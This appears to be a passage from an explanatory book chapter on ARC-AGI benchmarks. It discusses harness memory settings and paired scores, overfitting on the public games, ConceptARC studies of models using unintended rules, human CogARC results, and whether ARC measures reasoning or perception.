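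OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, though Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. Suppose Sol worked out on its fifth move that a lever reverses gravity, and that it should drop a block before pulling the lever. Unless it included this in its reply, it had to work it out again on the sixth move.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold no more than 42 screens. The sixth level of vc33 takes people about fifty actions, so a model playing it would have lost the start of the level, and all five earlier levels, before reaching the end.

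OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Compaction replaces the older part of a long history with a summary instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on each turn. It also completed all six levels of the game in which it had been stuck on the first level.

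OpenAI also used ARC Prize's recordings to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. The improved score was still below this average, but much closer to it than the official results were.

ARC Prize largely accepted OpenAI's point, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that developers may not use harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but may use general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that companies using different settings would no longer take quite the same test, but found this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

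The headline comparison in that article is less sound. Sol's 38.3% is for the public games, whereas the 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is an official score and therefore for the semi-private games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so comparing 38.3% with 30.16% doesn't settle which model was better.

### Paired scores

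ARC Prize now tests some models in two ways. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal connection and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the model company's own features for managing long sessions, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction.

| Model and reasoning setting | Date (2026) | Games | Standard | Provider Adapter | Harness not stated |
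|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | July | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own version) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | September | Semi-private | 38.6% | 98.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | September | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Semi-private | – | – | 97.46% |
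| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Semi-private | – | – | 97.72% |

The scores people usually quote for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. The difference is 36 points when both scores come from the max setting and 45 when both come from high. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

ARC Prize's list of results gives one score per model without naming the harness. For GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, it gives the Provider Adapter score. The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are so high that they probably come from a similar setup. GPT-5.6's 7.78% comes from the older harness, so part of the rise from 7.78% to 99.95% between July and September is due to the change of harness.

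The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes press coverage of the launch, including its own, for the same reason. It argues that the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain.

The better memory also saved money. At the max setting, a run cost $26,098 with the Standard harness and $17,332 with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was 3.66 times as fast.

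With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard score. The Next Web concludes that the software around the model mattered more than its reasoning effort. The result is puzzling, though, because the model should have little private reasoning to retain at that setting. Perhaps most of the gain came from keeping a usable history of the game, or perhaps the model reasoned in the visible part of its replies.

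### Is memory part of the system?

OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way the company trains it and customers use it. Its models learn to reason privately and then build on that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it removes something they rely on. A human tester likewise remembers on the sixth move what she concluded on the fifth, and wiping her memory after every key press would seem an unfair way to test her intelligence. The two settings also contain no information about the games.

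On the other side, The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. The objection is weakened by the article's own observation that OpenAI sells the memory features through the same interface. A better argument for the Standard harness is that it carries a model's whole reply over to the next turn, so the model can write down anything it may need later. GPT-5.6 apparently failed to record enough of what it had learned, while Astra reached 62.7% by using careful shorthand. An agent needs to be able to decide what to write down for any job too long to hold in memory, and the Provider Adapter makes weakness in that skill harder to see.

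The adapter also makes the test harder to inspect. It preserves the model's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read, so outsiders can't check what passes from one move to the next. Inspection was already limited with commercial models, because the company decides where the model ends and the harness begins, and could run its own tools behind the interface without anyone noticing.

The Provider Adapter score seems better for judging whether a model adapts to new tasks or relies on preparation. A model with general-purpose memory still has to discover the rules of a hidden game, so most of the difference between 62.7% and 98.6% comes from forgetting rather than preparation. The Standard score is still useful for comparing models under the same minimal setup. Neither score measures how many similar games a model played in training.

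### Public scores near 100%

Several harnesses have scored close to 100% on the 25 public games. Besides Schema and the one by Zeng and colleagues, the ARC Prize list includes Tycho with 100%, Retrodict with 99.9% and baseline1 with 99%, all from July 2026. In all three, the model works out rules for the game and tests them before relying on them. Retrodict, for example, makes the model check that its theory reproduces everything that has happened so far before taking another action.

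These scores carry less weight than official ones, mainly because anyone can study the public games. To show this, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on all of them by replaying moves recorded from people, and that would be useless on any other game.

The serious harnesses don't store solutions like that, but their developers can still tune them to the games. Suppose a harness finishes 20 of the 25 games. The developer watches the five failures, adds an instruction or a tool to fix each one, and runs the harness again. The score rises to 100%, but the fixes may not help with a new type of game, even if the developer was trying to keep the harness general. Developers also choose which run to submit, and ARC Prize generally doesn't verify these results.

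An experiment by Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, suggests how much knowing the games helps. In Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a small Gemini Flash model scored 37.33 out of 100 on its own. With notes that GPT-5.6 had written about what it had learned, the small model scored 96.42 and used a third as many tokens. Agno presents this as a way for companies to save money, which makes good sense. But the second run is a poor test of fluid reasoning, because the stronger model had already made most of the discoveries.

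Some public results are harder to dismiss. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score for Claude Opus 5 in a general toolkit that developers use for other products, so ARC-specific tricks are less likely to explain the result. Still, outside developers can test only on the public games, so the 99.95% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's official 30.16%, which comes from different games. Opus 5 also came out four months after the public games, so its training data may have included discussions or recordings of them.

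The competition is a better test of a specially built harness, because its final games are hidden. ARC Prize awarded the first mid-competition prize, for entries up to the end of June, to Tufa Labs, which used a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much as in the Duke harness. Faisal reports that the team had reached 72.56% by the end of the contest. The team had months to prepare for this type of game, so the score reflects a lot of that preparation. But its system also had to work out the rules of each hidden game for itself, which a perfect score on the public set doesn't require.

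## Does a high score show general abstract reasoning?

Even if a model solves hidden ARC tasks that are unlike anything in its training, its score can't show whether it used the ideas the designers had in mind, or whether it would be good at anything besides ARC. The score records only whether the final grid was right.

### Tasks grouped by concept

Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell released ConceptARC in 2023 to test how well a solver grasps particular concepts. It uses the ARC format, but each task centres on one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, above and below, or same and different. Each concept has ten tasks with three test inputs each, for a total of 480 test inputs. The designers wanted the tasks to be easy for people. Someone who understands "inside" should be able to apply it to objects of any shape, size or colour, so a solver that succeeds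 on only three of the ten "inside" tasks probably relies on something narrower.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC to study the rules behind the answers. They asked each of three reasoning models from 2025 for a written rule as well as an output grid. The models received the grids as rows of numbers or as images, with or without the option of running Python code, and had one attempt at each test input. The researchers compared the models' answers with earlier ones from people recruited online, who saw images and drew their answers in an editor.

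| Solver and reasoning effort | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, low | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| OpenAI o3, medium | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

Given text, o3 did slightly better than people, but all three models did very badly with images, largely because they misread the grids. More reasoning helped o3 with text, but it helped with images only when o3 could also run Python to analyse them with image-processing software. Claude's 60.2% would have been 72.5% if the graders had accepted correct grids in the wrong format, such as rows with brackets around them.

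### How the researchers graded the rules

Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the designers' own and classed it as "intended" if it used the concept behind the task, "unintended" if it fit all the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of graders working independently agreed 85% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points between models may mean little.

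The model may state a rule that it didn't use to find its answer. The researchers therefore checked whether each grid followed from its stated rule, and over 90% did. This is reassuring, but a model could still find its answer one way and state a different rule that gives the same grid.

Many unintended rules treated the colour codes as actual numbers. The odd-one-out task in the first chapter shows how. In ARC's code, blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3 and yellow is 4. "Keep the prime numbers", a rule nobody looking at coloured squares would think of, fits both demonstration pairs, because it keeps 2 and removes 1 in the first, and keeps 3 and removes 4 in the second. In the test input, orange is 7 and grey is 5, which are both prime, so the rule wrongly keeps all three squares.

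In one ConceptARC task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but failed on the test input. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude listed the rarest colours in numerical order and chose the second, which happened to be right.

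### Right answers from unintended rules

For right answers only, with models working from text and able to run Python, the rules fell into these classes:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

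About 27% of right answers from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of Claude's, came with a rule other than the intended one. Beger and colleagues put the human figure at 7%, but that counts every unclear or missing rule as acceptable. Leaving those out raises it to 9%, still far below the models' figures. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and numbers less often.

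People still seem to be ahead of o3 when wrong answers are counted too, but by less than in the table. Over all 480 test inputs, o3 gave an intended rule 57% of the time. People did so at least 54% of the time, or about 67% if their unclear rules were intended ones as often as the rest. Their true figure is probably higher still, because the earlier study did not collect rules from people who answered wrongly.

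The study also compares people who saw pictures with models that were given numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people who saw only numbers might take some of the same shortcuts, though nobody has tested this. They argue that shortcuts in the text version still matter because the usual claims about AI and ARC are based on that version.

It is unclear whether more reasoning leads to better rules. Without Python, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium produced 5 more intended rules and 37 more unintended ones. With Python, the same change produced 45 more intended rules and 4 more unintended ones. The researchers ran each condition only once, and in a smaller experiment, a model's rule stayed in the same class across all three runs for only about 55% of test inputs. The newest models may also behave differently from the three tested here.

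A preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2 suggests that the numbers matter in the official benchmarks too. The researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and from 23% to 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The researchers suspect that training on ARC tasks had overfitted the model to the usual digits. But language models may just read tables of digits better than tables of punctuation. Shuffling the digits, for instance so that 3 meant red, would help separate the two explanations.

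### Right rules that led to wrong answers

A model can also find the intended rule and still produce the wrong grid, most often when it works from images. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of test inputs but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was wrong about half the time, and Gemini's was wrong about four fifths of the time. Often the model had got the grid's dimensions wrong or put an object slightly out of place. Gemini's score of 5.8% therefore understates how often it found the intended rule.

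With text, this happened only 11 times each for o3 and Gemini, but 64 times for Claude. Some of Claude's cases were probably correct grids in the wrong format.

### When an unintended rule is a defect

An unusual rule is a problem if it fails on new cases. The percentages that Beger and colleagues publish make it possible to work out how often this happened. These are the counts for text with Python:

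| Model | Right answers with an intended rule | Right answers with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Every unintended rule fitted all the demonstrations, but nearly half of o3's came with a wrong answer to the test input. Graders may have been more likely to call a rule "intended" if it produced the right grid, which would exaggerate the contrast between intended and unintended rules. Even so, these figures are good evidence that many of the unintended rules were too narrow, not just odd to people.

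The 76 unintended rules that gave o3 right answers are harder to judge, because some might fail on other inputs. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works when the other shapes cover part of the bottom one, and it would have worked on all the test inputs for that task. It would fail if a hollow frame lay on top of a solid square.

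Other unintended rules are closer to the concept. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule erased magenta cells next to a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Having a clear path to the edge is a good definition of being outside, but the rule checks only a cell's immediate neighbours, so it would fail to erase the centre of a solid three-by-three magenta block.

Graders could judge strange rules more fairly by applying them to new inputs on which competing rules give different outputs. A rule that still gave the right outputs would get full credit, however odd its wording. ConceptARC's three test inputs per task would be a start, if the solver had to state one rule and use it for all three.

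Human-like rules would still have an advantage, because people can understand them and predict what the system will do next. Beger and colleagues consider this essential for AI systems that work with people, but note that unfamiliar reasoning can be welcome for finding new patterns in scientific data.

### How people go wrong

People don't always find the intended rule either. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks to 260 people, in a human version of the test called CogARC, and recorded every change they made to their grids. Participants had three attempts per task and learned after each one whether they were right. The 40 people supervised by video call solved 89.5% of the tasks on average. The 220 who took part online averaged 80.1%, with individual scores from 14% to 100%.

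Participants in CogARC often gave the same wrong answers. In one task, they had to complete a rotating pattern by adding a missing red piece. On the first attempt, 54 people drew the correct grid, while 71 drew one of three wrong grids. In another task, they had to turn connected groups of fewer than three cells green, and two wrong answers came up repeatedly. People who gave these wrong answers mostly worked about as directly as those who were right, so they seem to have been following a definite rule rather than guessing. Participants were not asked to state their rules, so this is an inference from what they drew.

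People also adopt rules that turn out to be wrong, but many of them make the same mistake, so a designer can notice it in testing and add a demonstration that excludes it. Testing a task only on people who see colours won't reveal that a rule about prime numbers also fits.

Practice didn't make the participants more accurate. Over a session of up to two hours, they started drawing sooner but made slightly more mistakes. Ahn and colleagues see this as consistent with a test of fluid reasoning, although tiredness could have hidden a small benefit. Seventy-five tasks is also very little practice compared with the millions of puzzles a developer can generate for a model.

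### Did ARC signal the arrival of reasoning models?

To argue that ARC scores reflect wider abilities, ARC Prize relies mainly on the benchmarks' history. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that making language models much larger between 2019 and 2024 did little to raise their ARC-AGI-1 scores. Scores then rose sharply with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark that precisely identified this change at the time. It also says that ARC-AGI-2 tracked the improvements in reasoning that made coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful.

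The claim about reasoning models is fairly convincing. Larger models kept failing the test and a new kind of model then passed it, so the test measured something that size alone did not provide. But this inference holds only for systems that were not built specifically for ARC. The Tiny Recursive Model, trained only on ARC data, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and it cannot write a sentence or a computer program.

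The claim about coding agents is weaker, because language models improved at so many things in 2025 that scores on almost any difficult test would have risen alongside coding agents. Such a match is also easier to find afterwards than to predict.

Around the time ARC-AGI-3 was released, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best models then scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% with its memory features on. Faisal reports that the organisers now link this progress to the year's advances in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They argue that the proofs and the games both draw on the ability to acquire goals, plan, remember and explore.

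The timing fits Chollet's prediction. But at least one model was very bad at either the games or the proofs without being bad at the other, which shouldn't happen if both depend on the same skills.

### A theorem-prover that was bad at games

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI pointed out that the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. The conjecture states that in any network that stays in one piece no matter which single link you cut, you can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

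The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after each move, which explains part of the low score. But even with its memory restored, Sol did worse on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The games are simple puzzles and the testers were ordinary members of the public, while Sol could settle a question that professional mathematicians had left open.

ARC Prize's explanation implies that the low score is the more revealing one. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it argues that reasoning models do well in a field if they know enough about it and if answers can be checked exactly, as in mathematics and programming. A player starts a new game with very little information, so on this view the game shows how well a model reasons without relevant knowledge. ARC Prize adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge in this way, which seems too strong, since a good mathematician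 may reason quite badly about contract law.

Another possible explanation is that ARC-AGI-3 measures a particular skill, such as keeping track of a long series of observations, that matters less in writing a proof. The large gain from better memory supports this, as does Sol's score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules are just as unfamiliar but all the information is given at once. Under either explanation, Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score was a poor guide to its mathematical ability.

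### What a correlation across models would show

A more systematic approach would be to compare many models' ARC scores with their results on other tests, such as programming, law or long-term planning. Vahdati and colleagues make a narrower comparison of 82 approaches across the three versions of ARC. They argue that the best sign of real improvement is whether a system's ability carries over from one version to the next, since a high score on a single version may come from preparing for it. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't show whether the ability carries over to other kinds of tests.

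Even a strong correlation could mislead. Six models in the earlier table of official scores have results for both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Their order is the same on both tests except that the bottom two swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Yet GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 are only 1.3 points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and about 90 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

The correlation is high mainly because the four models from the autumn beat the two from July on both tests, and partly because the harness changed. Any two abilities that improve over time will look related, even if neither depends on the other. A better study would compare models released at about the same time, using the same harness. Two models from November, for example, rank differently on the two tests. GPT-6.2 is two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 with the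 Standard harness, Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude and 70.3% for GPT-6.2.

### Why a test for people may mean something else for machines

Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This is why a short matrix test can help predict how a person will cope with unfamiliar work. Suppose matrix scores have a correlation of 0.6 with skill at learning new software. If someone scores two standard deviations above average on the matrices, the best guess is that they are 1.2 standard deviations above average at that skill.

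That calculation depends on how abilities are correlated in people, who have similar brains and broadly similar upbringings, rather than on the test itself. For example, a person's grip is a reasonable guide to their general strength, but a bench vice grips harder than any person and can't lift anything. Similarly, if a developer trained a model heavily on grid puzzles and very little on anything else, its puzzle score would no longer be a good guide to its other abilities.

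There is some direct evidence that the ARC-style tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between the difficulty of the 16 concepts for people and for models, although 16 is a small number for such a comparison. On counting tasks, o3 scored 80% when given the tasks as text and allowed to use Python, compared with 61% for people. On tasks about cleaning up a messy picture, it scored 47%, compared with 89% for people. Counting tasks usually need only a small output grid, while cleaning tasks require the solver to reproduce nearly the whole input, and the researchers think models struggle to write out complex grids.

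For people, the main difficulty seems to be finding the rule. In CogARC, a task's difficulty correlated strongly (0.61) with how complex the researchers had judged its rule to be, but hardly at all with the size of the grid or the number of changes needed. Participants could copy the input with one click, which spared them much of the work that models have to do. A person and a model can therefore get the same score but fail for different reasons, so researchers have to study models directly, rather than rely on studies of people, to learn what a model's score predicts.

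### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

ARC Prize doesn't treat mastery of its existing benchmarks as proof of general intelligence. It says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, and it expects to need new versions as that gap changes. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it also means that when a system gets a perfect score on one version, the designers look for a gap somewhere else.

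They now plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

Invention will be harder to score than grids or games. The earlier benchmarks have a correct grid or a finished level to check against, but a new idea may be good without matching anything the designers expected. ARC Prize has also validated its tasks by testing them on members of the public, who solved them in minutes, and people may not invent things as easily on demand.

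The designers will also have to say what counts as a new idea. They describe the mathematical results of 2026 as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, which suggests they don't think those results close the invention gap. But it is hard to believe that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, contained no new ideas. The distinction would be easier to defend if ARC-AGI-4 tested whether a system can come up with a worthwhile problem or a new concept without starting from a question that people have already made precise.

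## Does ARC test reasoning or seeing?

ARC tests both reasoning and seeing, and the balance depends on how the solver receives the grid. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which one limits AI systems, partly because they separated the two differently.

### The same shape in two formats

Suppose a task's rule is to colour the inside of any closed frame. One input has a green frame (3) on a black background (0):

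```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 3 3 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 3 3 3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Laid out like this, the numbers still form a picture. A language model reads them one after another, which is closer to this:

```
000000000033330000300300003003000033330000000000
```

The top of the frame is still four 3s in a row, at positions 11 to 14. But the left side is now at positions 11, 19, 27 and 35, with other numbers in between. If one of those four cells were missing, a person looking at the picture would notice the gap immediately, while someone working from the string would have to know the grid's width and check every eighth number. Real prompts mark where each row ends, so the model has all the information it needs, but it still has to work out which cells line up vertically, which a picture shows directly.

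In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) show one puzzle both as a picture and as lists of numbers. In the picture, the position of a yellow cell in one corner shows how far to rotate a green shape. They say people find the puzzle far harder as lists of numbers. This is plausible, but they offer it as an observation, not an experimental result.

Even among text formats, the layout affects performance. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* reports that a poor choice lowers performance by roughly 10% compared with comma-separated values, and that lists of coordinates do substantially worse. The rules are the same in every format, so their difficulty can't explain these differences.

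### Pictures for finding the rule, numbers for applying it

Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, split each task into two steps. A model first wrote down the rule, working from either numbers or images, and then applied it to the test input. These are the scores on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with one attempt each:

| Model | Rule from numbers, applied to numbers | Rule from images, applied to numbers | Rule from images, applied to images |
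|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Images helped a little with finding the rule. In one task, GPT-4o concluded from the numbers that it should select the most frequent number, but from the images it found the correct rule, to keep the large connected blocks. A gain of three points is only twelve tasks, so any one model's gain could be chance, but all three models improved.

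The loss from applying the rule to images is much larger, at 7 to 21 points. Zhang and colleagues found that models working from pictures of large grids confuse a cell with its neighbours. A model may therefore correctly infer that a shape should move to the wall but place it one column off, which exact scoring counts as a complete failure.

### Describing each picture first

Wang and colleagues tested whether poor perception explains why vision-language models do badly on ARC-style puzzles. First, a model described each image in words without seeing the others, so it couldn't compare inputs with outputs to work out the rule. Then a model received both the descriptions and the images and solved the task.

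The experiments used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and simpler rules. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of line drawings, only one of which shares a concept, and must decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees which combinations of objects make a board light up and predicts what new combinations will do.

| Puzzles | Model that solved them | Images only | With its own descriptions | With GPT-4o's descriptions |
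|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% | – |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | – |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% | 82.5% |

On ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions alone closed 85% of the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, which scored 93% by itself. At least on this test, LLaVA-1.5 could reason well enough when given descriptions of the pictures.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning on a sample of tasks and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. They conclude that about 80% of failures came from perception. Adding up their counts shows what changed when models got their own descriptions:

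| Puzzles | Tasks examined | Perception errors, before → after | Reasoning errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 50 | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 100 | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 |
| ACRE | 50 | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 |

Perception errors fell by 41 in total, but the models solved only 24 more tasks because reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34. This suggests that counting only the first mistake hides later ones. If a model misreads a grid and would also have missed the rule, its failure counts only as a perception error. The 80% figure is therefore an upper estimate of how many failures better perception would fix.

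Another limit is that these tests used images, whereas ARC Prize's official scores come mostly from grids sent as numbers. Wang and colleagues show that a low score from images is weak evidence of poor reasoning, but not that misread images explain the low scores on the official leaderboard, where models usually received no images.

### Does the first stage contain reasoning?

Wang and colleagues argue that their descriptions can't make the reasoning easier, since the model sees only one image at a time. But a description of a single image can already include much of the reasoning. If the first stage describes the grid above as "a closed green frame with a black interior", it has already identified the two facts the rule depends on. In Bongard-LOGO, if the model describes each symmetrical drawing as "symmetrical", it may later only have to notice that the word appears throughout one group.

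The prompts also told the model to look for things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Chollet counts these as core knowledge priors, which he assumes test-takers already have and does not intend the test to measure. On his view, supplying them is fair and removes an unintended obstacle.

Still, someone has to choose which features to mention, and the right choice usually depends on the other images. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* presents a program that describes ARC-AGI-3 screens. On one screen of the game bp35, the program found 792 pairs of aligned objects, all of them real but nearly all presumably irrelevant. Working out which facts matter is a large part of solving an ARC task, and it belongs partly to each stage.

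Writing the descriptions also gives the model extra steps before it answers, which can help by itself. A useful control would be to have the model write equally long text about the task without describing the images.

Newer studies avoid classifying each error as either perception or reasoning. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) measures how many of a model's failures disappear when it gets better visual information, and how many disappear when a stronger model reasons from what the first one saw. The two groups can overlap, and the balance differs between models and benchmarks. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), which tests how models learn visual concepts from a few examples, gave models a correct text version of each task. Ten of the models still had trouble finding the rule without images, scoring only 0.46 to 0.69 where guessing gives 0.5, though nearly all could apply a rule almost perfectly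 once it was stated.

### Vision ARC

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) introduces Vision ARC, a solver that uses no language and treats each task as turning one image into another.

It first enlarges the input grid by a random whole-number factor, places it at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells and fills the rest of the canvas with an eleventh colour. The odd-one-out input from the first chapter, which is two cells by eight, might become six by 24 in one corner or 16 by 64 across the middle. This teaches the network that a rule stays the same when the whole picture is larger or in a different place.

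The system then cuts the canvas into 1,024 patches of two by two cells and feeds them to a vision transformer, a standard type of image network in which every patch can use information from every other patch. The network predicts a colour for each cell of the output.

The network first learns from the 400 public training tasks, plus about 1,000 computer-generated pairs for each. A short list of numbers, called a task token, identifies each task. For a new task, the token starts with random values, and test-time training then adjusts it and the network's weights until they fit the demonstration pairs and rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of them. This takes about 70 seconds on one graphics card. When the network answers, it receives only the test input and the token, so anything it has learned about the rule must be in the token or the weights.

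Vision ARC answers each test input 510 times, with the grid in different sizes and positions, and submits the two most common answers. With 18 million parameters, it solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Combining it with a second kind of image network raised the score to 60.4%. Hu and colleagues compare that with a human average of 60.2%, which is slightly below the 64% quoted in an earlier chapter. On ARC-AGI-2, the combined system scored 11.1%.

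Hu and colleagues also measured how much the visual design contributed. A plain version that treated the grid as a single sequence, with no canvas, scored about 27%. Giving the network each cell's row and column added about 16 points, and the canvas and the changes in size and position added another 11.5. But when the finished system was changed to treat positions as a single sequence, it lost only 3.5 points. With enough varied training, the network apparently learned most of the two-dimensional layout on its own.

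Like the small networks in an earlier chapter, Vision ARC solves many of these tasks without words or general knowledge. Its results show that built-in assumptions about space help a great deal, but not that ARC is mainly a test of seeing. Vision ARC receives the exact colour code of every cell, so it can't mistake one colour for another or misjudge where a cell ends. It is "visual" in how it handles neighbouring cells, size and position. It still has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new input, which is what most people mean by inductive reasoning. Its low score on ARC-AGI-2, where several rules interact, suggests that good spatial assumptions aren't enough for harder rules, though it had trained only on ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

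*RoSeViT* (2026), which builds on this work, describes solving ARC as inducing a transformation rule "more than visual completion". Its network has a separate controller that must condense the task into one instruction before the rest of the network can use it.

### The objection that ARC leaves out language

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) argues that ARC is presented as a test of abstraction in general but covers only a narrow kind. Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish perceptual abstraction, such as recognising that two different shapes are both triangles, from conceptual abstraction, such as knowing that a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick are all measuring instruments even though they look nothing alike. They place ARC between the two but much closer to perceptual abstraction, and call what it tests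 visuospatial reasoning or perceptual analogy. Science and mathematics depend on concepts such as acceleration or natural selection, which people form and share largely through language.

They also cite research on human intelligence tests in support. A widely accepted theory divides fluid reasoning into deduction, reasoning about quantities, and induction. Psychologists test deduction mostly with words and often test induction with figures. ARC covers only induction. Specialists advise against estimating general intelligence from Raven's matrices alone for the same reason.

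Their other complaint is that visual tests are unfair to language models. Psychologists developed nonverbal tests partly for people who couldn't speak or read the language of the test. By the same logic, Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue, it is unfair to give a visual test to someone with poor sight, and language models are much worse at processing images than text. They cite the study by Wang and colleagues as evidence.

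An obvious objection is that language brings memorised knowledge back into the test. A question about what a thermometer and a clock have in common mostly tests whether the solver knows what they are for, and a language model has read about both thousands of times. A puzzle could instead use invented words, giving a family tree and a few sentences such as "Ana is Ben's tovi", then asking who else is a tovi. But if "tovi" means "mother's sister", a model that has read about the kinship terms of many cultures has a head start over most people.

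Arkoudas and Batzoglou take this problem seriously, but their benchmark, ProofGrid, gives up a lot to avoid it. Its problems require logical proofs about meaningless symbols, so knowledge of the world can't help. ProofGrid therefore tests deduction, which ARC largely leaves out, but it excludes thermometers, natural selection and every other concept that made language seem essential.

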